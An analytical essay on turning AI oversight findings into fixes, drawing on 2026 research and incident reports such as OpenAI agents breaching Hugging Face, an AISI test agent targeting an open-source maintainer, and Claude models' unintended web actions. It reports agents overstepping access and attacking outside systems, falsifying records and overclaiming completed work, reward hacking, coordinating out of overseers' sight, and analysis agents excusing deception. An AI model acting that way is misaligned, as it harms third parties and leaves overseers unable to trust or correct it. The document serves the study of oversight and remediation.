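# Making oversight findings actionable for the people who can fix them

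## Who can fix what: findings, recipients and remedies

Companies now hand programming, research and office work to AI agents, and people or other AI systems check what those agents did. These checks produce findings, which are statements, with evidence, that an AI system did something it should not have done. A finding changes nothing until it reaches someone who can understand it and change whatever caused the behaviour. Whether that happens depends partly on who gets the finding and partly on what the report contains. Researchers in software engineering, medicine, incident reporting and machine learning have each studied parts of this problem.

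### Agents, trajectories and oversight

*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent as a large language model and a harness, the program code around the model. The harness sends the model its instructions and the history so far. The model returns either a final reply or a request to use a tool, such as a search or a database update. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the history and calls the model again, until the task ends.

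The trajectory is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results. It can be long. In *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (Galeone, Park and colleagues, 2026), one agent took 129 turns and made 114 calculator calls on a single financial-modelling question.

Scalable oversight means methods that help people supervise AI work they could not check well unaided. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) names two obstacles to checking an agent's work. The agent may act faster than a person can review, or it may work outside the reviewer's expertise. In many proposals, a less capable but more trusted system monitors a stronger one, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the field this way too. A critic, for example, is a model that comments on another model's work, and the actor is the model that then revises that work. According to *Comprehension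 Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols in production.

Many of these problems seem to start in reinforcement learning, the part of training in which developers let a model attempt tasks, score each attempt with a number (the reward), and adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. One reward often covers a whole attempt, as Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, so training can strengthen a bad step in an attempt that looked successful. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) defines reward hacking as passing the evaluation checks without completing the intended task.

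### Authority and expertise

The recipient of a finding is the person, team, organisation or model it is sent to. A recipient's authority is the changes they are both permitted and able to make. Their expertise is what they already know that helps them understand the finding and choose a fix. A fix removes or reduces the cause of a problem, whereas cleaning up only repairs its effects.

Authority and expertise often sit with different people. An executive who can stop a release usually cannot read a trajectory, and an outside researcher who reads trajectories may have no way to change the product. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats the two as separate conditions. It says effective oversight requires causal power (some available action makes a real difference), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation and of what would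 help), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. It also warns about "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) likewise separates permission to act from the skill and the willingness to do so.

Both are conceptual frameworks and don't establish how often each condition fails in practice. But they explain why people correct individual errors much more often than they fix the causes. In one of Gaube and colleagues' examples, a radiologist corrects an error in an AI-generated report, which protects one patient. Retraining the system would protect the next patient, but that is the job of different staff in a different layer of oversight.

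### One finding, several possible fixes

In an invented case, a wholesaler uses a bookkeeping agent for its month-end close. A clerk asks the agent to reconcile March's 212 supplier invoices, which means matching each one to a payment in the bank record, and then to close the month. The agent finds payments for 195. At step 84 of the trajectory, the closing tool returns an error because 17 invoices are still open. In steps 85 to 101, the agent sets all 17 to "paid". It closes the month at step 102 and reports in its final message that all invoices are reconciled.

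This is quite plausible, and mild compared with the real agent incidents of 2026. Smyth and colleagues asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files, then compared each final response with the transcript. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the response either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. The researchers chose demanding reviews because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates will not carry over to bookkeeping. The pattern is also common in programming. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that overstated success made up 69.3% of the false claims studied.

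Reopening the 17 invoices cleans up this incident, but the same thing can happen again in April. A fix to prevent that could go in several places, each with a different owner.

| Recipient | Can change | Needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk who uses the agent | The 17 invoices; whether to use the agent for the next close | Which invoices are wrong, how to correct them, whom to tell |
| Deploying firm's engineer | Tool permissions, such as the right to set "paid" | The exact tool calls, the permissions in force, how to replay the run |
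| Product team that built the agent | Instructions; acceptance checks, which decide whether a task counts as done | The instructions the agent had, what the existing check tested, whether other customers see the same thing |
| Model developer's training team | Rewards and training data | How often the model does this across tasks and instructions, and which reward might favour it |
| Safety lead | Whether to release, restrict or withdraw | Frequency, severity, whether other safeguards catch it, what remains uncertain |
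| Regulator | Orders to correct, inform or withdraw, within its legal powers | Who suffered harm, the timeline, the likely cause in plain terms, which other firms use the system |

An overseer has to choose a row, and the evidence suggests that models choose badly by default. Galeone and colleagues sorted 20 failed trajectories of one finance agent by who should fix the problem. Under their rules, 13 belonged to whoever writes the agent's instructions, 3 to the owner of the tools, 4 to the owner of the model and none to the owner of the data. They then gave the same trajectories to four other models without the rules. These models attributed the failure to the agent's model in 66 of 80 labels. In 12 of its 20 labels, Claude Opus 5 did this while quoting an instruction that the agent had violated. The researchers think the four models were instead answering the question of who erred.

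If that holds more widely, automated overseers will send most findings to the training team, including many that a product team could deal with in an afternoon. The count comes from only nine test questions, though, and the researchers supplied the definition of ownership. The assigned owner also changes between runs. One question failed three times, and its owner was tools, then instructions, then tools again.

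Product teams can write some acceptance checks as ordinary code. *FinBalance* (2026), a benchmark of accounting tasks, has one metric that scores the balance sheet a model reports and another that rebuilds the balance sheet from the model's journal entries. A similar check would count the invoices that have a bank payment and compare the result with the number marked "paid". In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), checks of this sort caught 60% of failures, or 96% when combined with a check that the agent had made every required call. They raised no false alarms in 63 episodes, while a statistical monitor of the agent's behaviour caught 54% of failures and raised 11 false alarms. The researchers wrote the checks after inspecting failures from the same setting, so the checks' catch rates are probably inflated.

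Some causes of a model's failures are visible only to the team that trained it. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) reports that some synthetic training tasks required abilities the agent did not have, such as reading images without a working image service. The agent could then earn reward for making up plausible results, or "false progress". An audit of 4,352 trajectories confirmed four cases of reward hacking, all from repeated runs of a single task. Four cases is not many, but they suggest that the task needs repair, which no clerk or outside researcher could have seen.

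### The same finding, written twice

Here is the bookkeeping finding as the firm's engineer might get it.

> This finding is for the engineer who maintains the accounting integration. On 2 April the bookkeeping agent marked 17 invoices from March as paid, but the bank record shows no payment for any of them. Steps 85 to 101 of the attached run show the changes, and step 84 shows the closing tool's error just before them. The agent's account can write to the status field, and the field accepts "paid" with no bank reference. Please make the tool reject "paid" when the reference is empty, and add a status "needs review" that the agent may use instead. To test the change, please replay the run from step 84 ten times, then run the agent on the two attached ledgers, which contain unmatched invoices of other kinds. No invoice without a payment should end up as "paid" by any route, and the agent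 should still process the matched ones. The clerk has the list of the 17 invoices and is reopening them.

The training team needs something else. (The numbers are as invented as the rest.)

> This finding is for the team that trains the model on office tasks. When a tool blocks completion, the model sometimes falsifies a record. We ran 40 bookkeeping tasks in which some invoices had no payment. The model marked at least one of these invoices as paid in 14 runs and disclosed it in 2. When explicitly instructed to leave unmatched invoices open, it still did so in 9 of 40. In a stock-count task, it altered counts in 6 of 40. We suspect that some training tasks reward the final state ("month closed") without comparing it with the source records. We cannot see the graders, so we suggest first rescoring a sample of high-reward runs against the records. If we are right, we recommend changing the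 grader to make that comparison and to reward honest reports of unfinished work. We also recommend testing on tasks not used in training, including some outside accounting, and measuring false entries, undisclosed gaps, and completion on tasks that the model can finish honestly.

One trajectory is enough for the engineer, because the permission is wrong even if the agent rarely misuses it. For the training team, a single trajectory is weak evidence. They need to know how often the problem occurs, along with some evidence that clearer instructions don't solve it and a guess about the reward's role that they can check quickly.

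An overseer can write both from one investigation. In *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018) proposed a single layered record from which each audience takes what it needs, with traces of the system's internals at the bottom and assurance about policy at the top. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) argue that detail which helps developers may overwhelm end users, and that a simplified account may not satisfy a regulator. This is a reason not to send everyone the whole record, even though that would be simpler.

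*Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (Mansi, Kim and Riedl, 2026) suggests a workable rule for deciding what information to keep. Designers should write down which action each piece of information is meant to support, then test whether users take it. The paper draws on interviews with nine doctors and five teachers, and links 12 kinds of information to 60 actions that they said they would take. Because the interviews recorded intentions in imagined scenarios, these links are hypotheses about what people actually do.

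### A chain of five probabilities

A finding leads to a fix only if five things happen in turn:

P(fix) = P(reached) × P(understood, given reached) × P(has authority, given understood) × P(acts, given authority) × P(the change works, given action)

Each factor is the probability that a step succeeds, given that all the earlier steps did. The product can never exceed its smallest factor. Suppose four factors are 0.9 and one is 0.1. The chance of a fix is then about 0.07. Raising the four high factors to 1 brings it only to 0.10, while raising the low one to 0.5 brings it to 0.33. The chance of a fix can also be low when no single factor is, since five factors of 0.8 give only 0.33.

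Choosing a recipient involves trade-offs between the links. Sending a report to an executive instead of an engineer may make it more likely that the recipient has the authority to act, but less likely that they understand the finding. Sending it to both can help, but Gaube and colleagues found a risk of diffused responsibility when they worked through a hiring system with two designated overseers. The sender should therefore name the other recipients in each version and state what they have been asked to do.

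Chen and colleagues' data give a rough idea of where the process from report to fix breaks down. They followed 255 bug reports from four open-source agent projects, all about failures that depended on both the model and the harness. In 38 cases, no human developer took part in the discussion. In 116, developers took part without committing to where the fix belonged, and in 39 they attributed the failure to the model. Only 62 ended with a merged change to the harness. If every merged change worked and no later model solved any of the other problems, the fix rate (the share of reported problems that are then fixed) is roughly 24%. The researchers kept only reports that had drawn discussion or a linked code change, so the rate across all reports is probably lower.

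A ready-made change did not guarantee a fix either. Users had submitted their own harness changes in 114 of the 255 cases, and developers merged 43. In one report about OpenAI's coding agent Codex, only the authority link failed, because the report reached a developer who understood it but thought the remedy lay outside the harness. The agent had overwritten a user's edits, and the user proposed that the harness check file versions before applying changes. The developer replied that the team had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level."

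It is easy to overestimate how much a fix will help. Galeone and colleagues let an automated loop read trajectories and rewrite the finance agent's instructions. Its best version gained 14 percentage points on the development questions. On a held-out test, made up of cases that nobody used to design the fix, the gain was 1.5 points, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to +7.2. Noise was part of the problem, since seven identical runs of the unchanged agent had passed anywhere from 105 to 123 of 149 criteria. The small gain is also somewhat at odds with the count that attributed 13 of 20 failures to instructions, because better instructions should then have helped more, though the version used in the held-out test had only two added paragraphs. A change made to save money did hold up on the held-out test, where moving document extraction to a cheaper model and adjusting how the agent used its tools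 cut the cost to about a third.

Instructions look like a weak remedy for reward hacking in particular. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test that plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, found that telling agents to avoid strategies that would not generalise did not reliably reduce cheating. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* found that telling agents not to replace missing software components reduced the practice but did not end it, and some agents broke rules they had just quoted. This favours the permission change for the bookkeeping agent, because it works whether or not the model follows its instructions.

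Changes to training do not guarantee a fix. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI reported reducing its o3 model's false claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews, though nobody outside OpenAI can tell what the figure would have been without such training.

### What a remediation-ready report contains

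A remediation-ready report gives a named recipient the evidence, the likely cause, a change they have the authority to make, and a test of whether the change worked. In practice, the report needs a few more fields than these.

| Field | In the engineer's report | Link it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Named recipient, and where to forward the report if the choice is wrong | Engineer for the accounting integration | Reached; has authority |
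| What happened and what should have happened | 17 invoices marked paid without payments | Understood |
| Evidence, with step numbers and the records that contradict the agent | Steps 84 to 101; the bank record | Understood |
| Conditions: model and harness versions, instructions, permissions | Write access to the status field | Understood; the change works |
| Frequency and severity | One run, 17 invoices, month closed wrongly | Acts |
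| Likely cause, with confidence and rival explanations | Field accepts "paid" with no reference | Understood; the change works |
| Proposed change within the recipient's authority | Reject "paid" when the reference is empty | Has authority; acts |
| Test, with held-out cases, number of runs and a pass mark set in advance | Ten replays and two other ledgers | The change works |
| Other recipients and what they are doing | Clerk reopens the invoices | Acts |

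Existing tools and forms cover parts of this list. The diagnostic tools in *AgentFixer* (2026) return a root cause, the agents affected, a severity grade and a recommended remedy, but not a recipient or a test. Outsiders may struggle to supply evidence and conditions, because developers and deployers hold the activity logs, system documentation and tool information that *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists as the means of finding causes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) treats how much a first report should have to say about causes as an open question, and some official forms leave the definitive cause for a later report.

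The cause field needs the most caution. Identifying the agent and step that caused a failure is called failure attribution. Galeone and colleagues' automated analyser identified the same fault as an independent model reader in 75 of 80 comparisons, but it placed the decisive step within five steps of the reader's choice in only 45. In one case, the analyser stated that correcting a single decision would make every later check pass, but another run of the same question had made that decision correctly and still failed all eight checks. Someone who had read only the first trajectory would have had little reason to doubt the diagnosis, so a report that proposes a cause should check it against a second run where possible.

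## Case reports from the AI agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had seen part of the behaviour behind the break-in about six weeks earlier. The company later published a dated account of who noticed what, so readers can see roughly where in the company the finding stopped. Agents also acted against outsiders in incidents reported that year by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

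### Three chances to stop the OpenAI agents

In May, agents in OpenAI's training runs began leaving messages for one another on an internal service that supplied their software packages. OpenAI had meant these agents to work alone, many of them without internet access. According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, an internal team first saw an agent using this improvised message board in late May, and also saw some forbidden internet access.

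On 27 June, a security monitor raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack, and saw that the agents were using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' traffic knocked the service out. Responders then found that someone had gained administrator control of it, so they took it offline, rebuilt it and fixed the flaws they knew about. The tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents had a new message board, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

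OpenAI's shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says that the message board and its significance "were not apparent to the leaders responsible" for the July response. These leaders had plenty of authority, and their teams acted within a day. But the finding they had was about a compromised service, so they repaired the service. The repair seemed to work at first. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July, but another succeeded about 35 hours later.

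The May sighting seems to have failed at the first link of the chain, because it never reached the people who ran the July response. It is less clear where the June alert failed. It reached people whose advice counted, but they may have misread it, or understood it and judged the risk acceptable. An alert about hacking is easy to dismiss when it comes during a hacking test. OpenAI's report does not give the responders' reasoning, and *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, criticises this omission.

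Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion on its own. It reported the attack to law enforcement and disclosed it publicly on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It therefore had a well-evidenced finding but did not know whom to send it to. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking about its own data.

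A new alert on 19 July led OpenAI to files that its agents had stored elsewhere, and on 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among them. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials, and said that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. By then the intrusion had been over for a week. Neither company could have made the connection from its own records, which is a good reason to include exact identifiers (account names, server names, times) in a report even when the sender doesn't know what they mean.

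### What the outside investigators could tell OpenAI

OpenAI also brought in two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

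This report had two versions. OpenAI received a private one with over 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, and allowed no more than thirty in the public one to protect its intellectual property. The two sides had also agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did, what they were thinking and whether they hid it. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how OpenAI could address it, and whether the planned fixes were adequate.

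Of the fields in a remediation-ready report, METR supplied the evidence, the conditions and part of the cause. OpenAI wrote the rest, including the proposed changes and the tests of those changes. This is partly unavoidable, since only OpenAI can change its training. An outsider could still have reviewed the plan, but the agreement ruled that out.

METR's account also describes how AI systems performed at writing up findings. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which METR found hard to follow and which often failed to highlight the most important findings. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading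 about. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as routine diagnostics, and the analysis agent's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the episode, suggested that the first had been too harsh.

METR saw no sign that its analysis agents lied deliberately, though it was not confident it would have noticed. It also thought different prompting could have reduced many of these problems. Even so, an overseer that excuses the agent it is reporting on will understate severity, and severity is often what persuades a recipient to act.

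The agents in the incident could have reported it themselves. METR's search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others that they had nobody to tell. One agent called for urgent containment, but it posted the call on the message board, so the warning went to the other agents. A reporting channel inside the test environment might have helped, although METR notes that the agents that mentioned the lack of a channel never looked for one.

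### The UK AI Security Institute and the open-source project

AISI handled its incident much faster. On 28 July, its security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a machine that was running a cybersecurity test. Within minutes, the team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity. They found that the agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site that hosts software, and had invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

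The agents had been taking unsanctioned actions since 25 July, about three days before anyone at AISI noticed. A review of all 122 runs found 19 such actions in 10 of them. Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. AISI told GitHub, the users the agent had approached and other affected parties, and published its report on 5 August. It found no evidence of real-world harm.

The short path from the alert to people who could both read the transcript and stop the test probably helped AISI act quickly. But data leaving for the open internet is also a more alarming signal than odd traffic inside a company's network, and two cases are too few to separate these explanations.

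AISI named several causes. The agent was persistent, the task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed. AISI had also left internet access open, had no monitor watching the test live, and had not told the agent to leave real people alone. AISI could change all of these except the agent's persistence. It also reported that some agents acted this way even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly, which suggests that the faulty prompt is not a full explanation.

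The rest of the problem was Anthropic's to fix, since only Anthropic could retrain Mythos 5. AISI's follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published on 23 October, examined why the model had acted as it did. AISI replayed the scenario and varied what the model knew. Telling it that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. In August, AISI had been unsure whether the model believed it was in a fictional test. The replays make it less likely that such a belief explains the attacks. They also suggest that adding a line about real people to the prompt would not have helped much.

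Anthropic published its own review that month, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". In AISI's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often. They also said more often that they were being tested, so it's hard to know how much of the improvement would hold in a situation that did not look like a test.

### Anthropic's incidents and the Philadelphia police

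On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems, one of which had gone undetected for months, according to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a later search of Anthropic's records, which traced the problem to a setup error. The instructions stated that the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online. All of the cases came from tests built by the same outside partner. Whoever configures that partner's tests was the obvious person to tell, and had the authority to fix the error.

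On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, the model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal.

In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up marked as spam, which kept the damage small. But the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*.

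The police needed to know which tip was false before a detective spent time on it. They had no control over the model and didn't need an account of its training. A notice with the date and text of the tip would have been enough, and Anthropic could have sent it before it understood anything about the cause. The fuller report for the people who train the model can reasonably take longer. If a company waits to send both at once, the people affected wait for an analysis they can't use. Some of the two months was spent on detection, though, and a rule requiring prompt notice would not have shortened that part.

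### Containment, repairs and tests

After each incident, the organisation first cut off some form of access. This limits the harm and can be done in an hour, but the model is just as likely to do the same thing when access is restored. The table separates these measures from changes to the model's environment and changes to the model itself.

| Organisation | Containment | Changes to the surroundings | Changes to the model |
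|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Disabled ExploitGym; cut network access; shut down the research model behind most of the activity and stopped its training | Stronger isolation; monitoring of models' written reasoning; clearer rules on who may stop and restart tests | More safety data and safety rewards in training, with thresholds for stepping in during a run |
| AISI | Ended the runs; isolated the machines | Tighter internet controls; live monitoring; checks that tasks are solvable | Outside its authority |
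| Anthropic | Suspended live internet access in internal evaluations | A classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a human | Newer models attacked less in AISI's replays |

Some of these measures are still plans. AISI's August report announced its new controls as work in progress, and OpenAI was still developing several of its own. The measures also don't fully match the problems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for aggressive probing, escapes and unexpected internet access. A false tip sent through a website that the model was allowed to visit is none of these, so the classifier might well have missed it. Suspending internet access in evaluations stops such tips there, but some of the website actions happened during ordinary internal use.

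OpenAI's most interesting change is that it now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if they receive a page about it and cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the page is a false alarm. On 27 June, the responders needed a reason to stop the test, whereas the new rule would have required a reason to let it continue. This addresses the "acts" link directly, and responders can follow the rule without grasping the full meaning of the alert. It could be disruptive if false alarms are common, and staff under pressure to keep experiments running may become quick to declare alerts false.

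OpenAI tested some of its safeguards against the incident. It reported that the monitoring it now runs would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. In preliminary experiments, a second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each transcript tested. OpenAI also reran ExploitGym with the instructions and harness from its commercial products and found that they could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

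The first two results come from replaying a known incident, and OpenAI says it tuned the monitors in its investigation to recognise the behaviours seen in July. If the monitor it now runs shares that tuning, the replay is not a held-out test and is weak evidence of how the monitor would handle the next incident, which will presumably look different. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, the LessWrong posting of METR's report, worried that coordination among hundreds of agents may not be visible in any single transcript, so staff could get accurate alerts and still not see what was going on.

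The hundredfold drop is surprising given the evidence that instructions do little against reward hacking. OpenAI changed the instructions and the harness together, so the instructions may account for only part of the drop. The result also concerns products rather than capability tests. The agents in July ran without these safeguards because OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full capabilities, and anyone running similar tests will have the same reason to leave them out.

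So far, the evidence for the training changes concerns only the cause of the problem. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that probing of off-limits infrastructure became more common as the run went on and was sometimes rewarded. These reports do not show whether retraining removes the habit or whether the fix carries over to new situations.

### Did the agents go rogue?

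TechTarget's headline is typical of the summer's press coverage, although the article attributes several of the cases to unintended openings such as configuration errors. Ranjit Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, objects to the "rogue" framing because it treats the agents' autonomy as the cause and so hides the conditions that OpenAI controlled. OpenAI chose the test, gave the agents wide freedom in pursuing it, ran the shared service and decided to restart. Singh calls the freedom to choose a course of action "delegated discretion", a term from earlier work with Samir Passi, and argues that whoever delegates it remains responsible for its limits.

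Singh's second point is about who receives the findings. An evaluation researcher saw odd model behaviour, a security system detected suspicious network activity, an infrastructure operator saw a service fault and Hugging Face saw an intruder, and each view suggested a different response. Singh proposes that OpenAI's safety team should assess the findings of research and security staff together before any restart, with the power to refuse and a duty to record its reasons. This fits the events of 5 to 7 July well, but it would have worked only if someone had passed on the May and June sightings, which a sign-off meeting does not guarantee.

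METR's findings on motive mostly support Singh. METR had an analysis agent label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour of recruitment. Of these, 97 wanted information about the program that would score their work, or access to it, and for about 60% that was the main motive. Agents could have several motives, and 89 hoped to find solutions to their tasks or records of other attempts. METR did not check the labels closely. The test itself gave the agents these motives. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. That figure probably reflects both the agents' motives and the time they had, because impossible tasks also keep agents working longer, which gives them more time to find a message board.

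The agents misunderstood the scoring. They already had a way to produce correct answers without doing the task, but believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this. An accurate description of the scoring might therefore have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but the agents would still have cheated, leaving OpenAI with inflated test scores and less reason to investigate them.

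This is where I think Singh's argument needs a supplement.

The agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. Of the 533 on the board for at least four hours, over 90% joined in anyway, and ethical doubts only rarely changed what they did. One justified joining by saying "task impossible, peers doing it". Another, in much the same conditions, called the activity malicious and stayed out. In AISI's replays, Mythos 5 also attacked whether or not it knew the target was real. A company that fixed only the test would still have a model with these habits, and they would reappear elsewhere.

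OpenAI also controlled the training, so the company is still responsible. But the incident contains at least two findings for different people. One is for the people who run the tests, and is about impossible tasks, shared services and restarts. The other is for the people who train the models, and is about what an agent does when it is stuck. "Rogue agent" is a poor description for both groups, because neither can tell from it what to change.

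### How far case reports can be trusted

These few incidents became public because they were serious or because outsiders noticed them. METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Disclosure is also uneven. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed another incident, in which its agents took over a German wiki, only after Reuters had written about it. Findings that reached the right engineer on the first day and led to a quiet fix probably never became public.

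The reports also came from organisations with a stake in them. OpenAI described its own failures and judged its own repairs. AISI, which had left the internet access on, called itself "a capable organisation with strong safety practices". METR took no payment but depended on OpenAI for access, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR acknowledged that it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this had affected some drafting decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. One LessWrong commenter argued that such a report cannot count as independent. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the team back when its first data proved incomplete. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter that OpenAI had still not released the logs, which would let others check the findings.

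The lack of a comparison group matters most for judging the decision of 27 June, because hindsight makes the alert look like an obvious reason to stop. A fair judgement would require knowing how many similar alerts responders had let pass with no bad result, and how many tests they had stopped unnecessarily. The case shows that a finding can reach capable people and still change nothing, but without those figures it cannot show how often that happens or whether a better-written alert would have made a difference.

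## What incident-report rules require, and what became of the recommendations

Aviation and the coroners' courts of England and Wales have some figures on how often recipients act on a report, or at least answer it. In both, investigators must address each report to a specific recipient, who has a deadline for answering.

### Reports that name a recipient

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention is the international standard for investigating air accidents, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains it. Under the annex, investigators work only to prevent further accidents and do not apportion blame. If they think prompt action is needed at any stage of the investigation, they must recommend it to the appropriate authorities, including those in other countries. A state that receives a recommendation has 90 days to tell the sender what it has done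 or is considering, or why it will do nothing. The sender must record the replies, and the recipient must monitor the progress of any action it takes. EU law also gives the investigators 60 days to tell the recipient whether they consider the reply adequate.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which also investigates rail, road, sea and pipeline accidents, grades the replies to its recommendations and can keep a recommendation open for years. By its own count, recipients have adopted roughly 80% of its recommendations. That is a high rate for a body that cannot order anyone to act, but adoption can be very slow. For decades, the NTSB urged US railways to install systems that automatically stop a train before a collision. Congress made the systems compulsory on many lines in 2008, after a head-on crash in California killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them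 at the end of 2020.

In England and Wales, a coroner who finds that a continuing danger could kill others must write a report to prevent future deaths. The coroner sends it to a person or organisation they believe may have the power to act. The recipient has 56 days to set out what it has done or will do, with a timetable, or to explain why it proposes no action. Official guidance tells coroners to describe the danger and leave the remedy to the recipient, who presumably knows the hospital or road involved better.

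*Preventable Deaths Involving Medicines* (France, Aronson, Heneghan and colleagues, 2023) examined 704 coroners' reports from 2013 to 2022. Recipients should have sent 1,245 replies, but the researchers could not find 630 (51%) on the judiciary's website. Some replies may have gone unpublished, so the true response rate was probably higher than 49%. The law sets no penalty for failing to reply, but in 2025 the Chief Coroner began publishing the names of recipients who had not replied.

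The 80% figure measures changes that the NTSB accepted and the 49% figure measures letters, so comparing them doesn't show that aviation fixes more of its problems. The NTSB also deals with the same few regulators year after year, while coroners write to many organisations that may never hear from them again.

Under both systems, a recipient can comply in full by explaining why it will do nothing, so every recipient could reply on time without anything becoming safer. Coroners also have no role in checking whether promised changes took place.

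### Strong and weak fixes

A recipient who does act may still choose a change that achieves little. Hospitals can use the action hierarchy to judge in advance how effective a change is likely to be. The patient safety centre of the US Department of Veterans Affairs developed it, and the National Patient Safety Foundation included it in *RCA2* (2015), a guide to root cause analysis, the review that a hospital team carries out after a serious error. Actions count as strong if they redesign equipment or processes to make the error difficult or impossible, and as weak if they rely on people to remember and take more care.

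| Strength | In a hospital | For the bookkeeping agent |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | A connector that does not fit the wrong tube; a simpler process | The tool rejects "paid" when the bank reference is empty |
| Intermediate | Checklists; software changes; more staff | The software compares "paid" invoices with bank payments and shows the clerk any mismatch |
| Weak | Training; new policies; warnings; double checks | A new line in the agent's instructions; a request that the clerk look twice |

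The guide recommends taking at least one strong or intermediate action after every review and measuring whether each action worked. Hospitals often don't do this. *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?* (Hibbert, Thomas, Deakin and colleagues, 2018) graded 1,137 recommendations from 227 reviews in the Australian state of Victoria. It rated 8% as strong, 44% as medium and 48% as weak, and 72% of the reviews contained no strong recommendation.

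*Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger, Shah and colleagues, 2017) found a similar pattern in 302 reviews at a US medical institution. Of the 731 solutions proposed, 20% were training, the most common type, and 15% were reminders of existing policy. The same types of event kept recurring, sometimes after several reviews. This fits the idea that weak fixes don't work, but a busy hospital would see some repeats anyway, and the study had no comparison group with stronger fixes.

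Review teams may make weak recommendations partly because they lack the authority to carry out stronger ones. A team can usually arrange a training session by itself, but new equipment needs a budget and a redesigned drug label needs the manufacturer. If so, better analysis alone won't produce stronger recommendations. The reports would also have to go to someone who controls the budget or the label.

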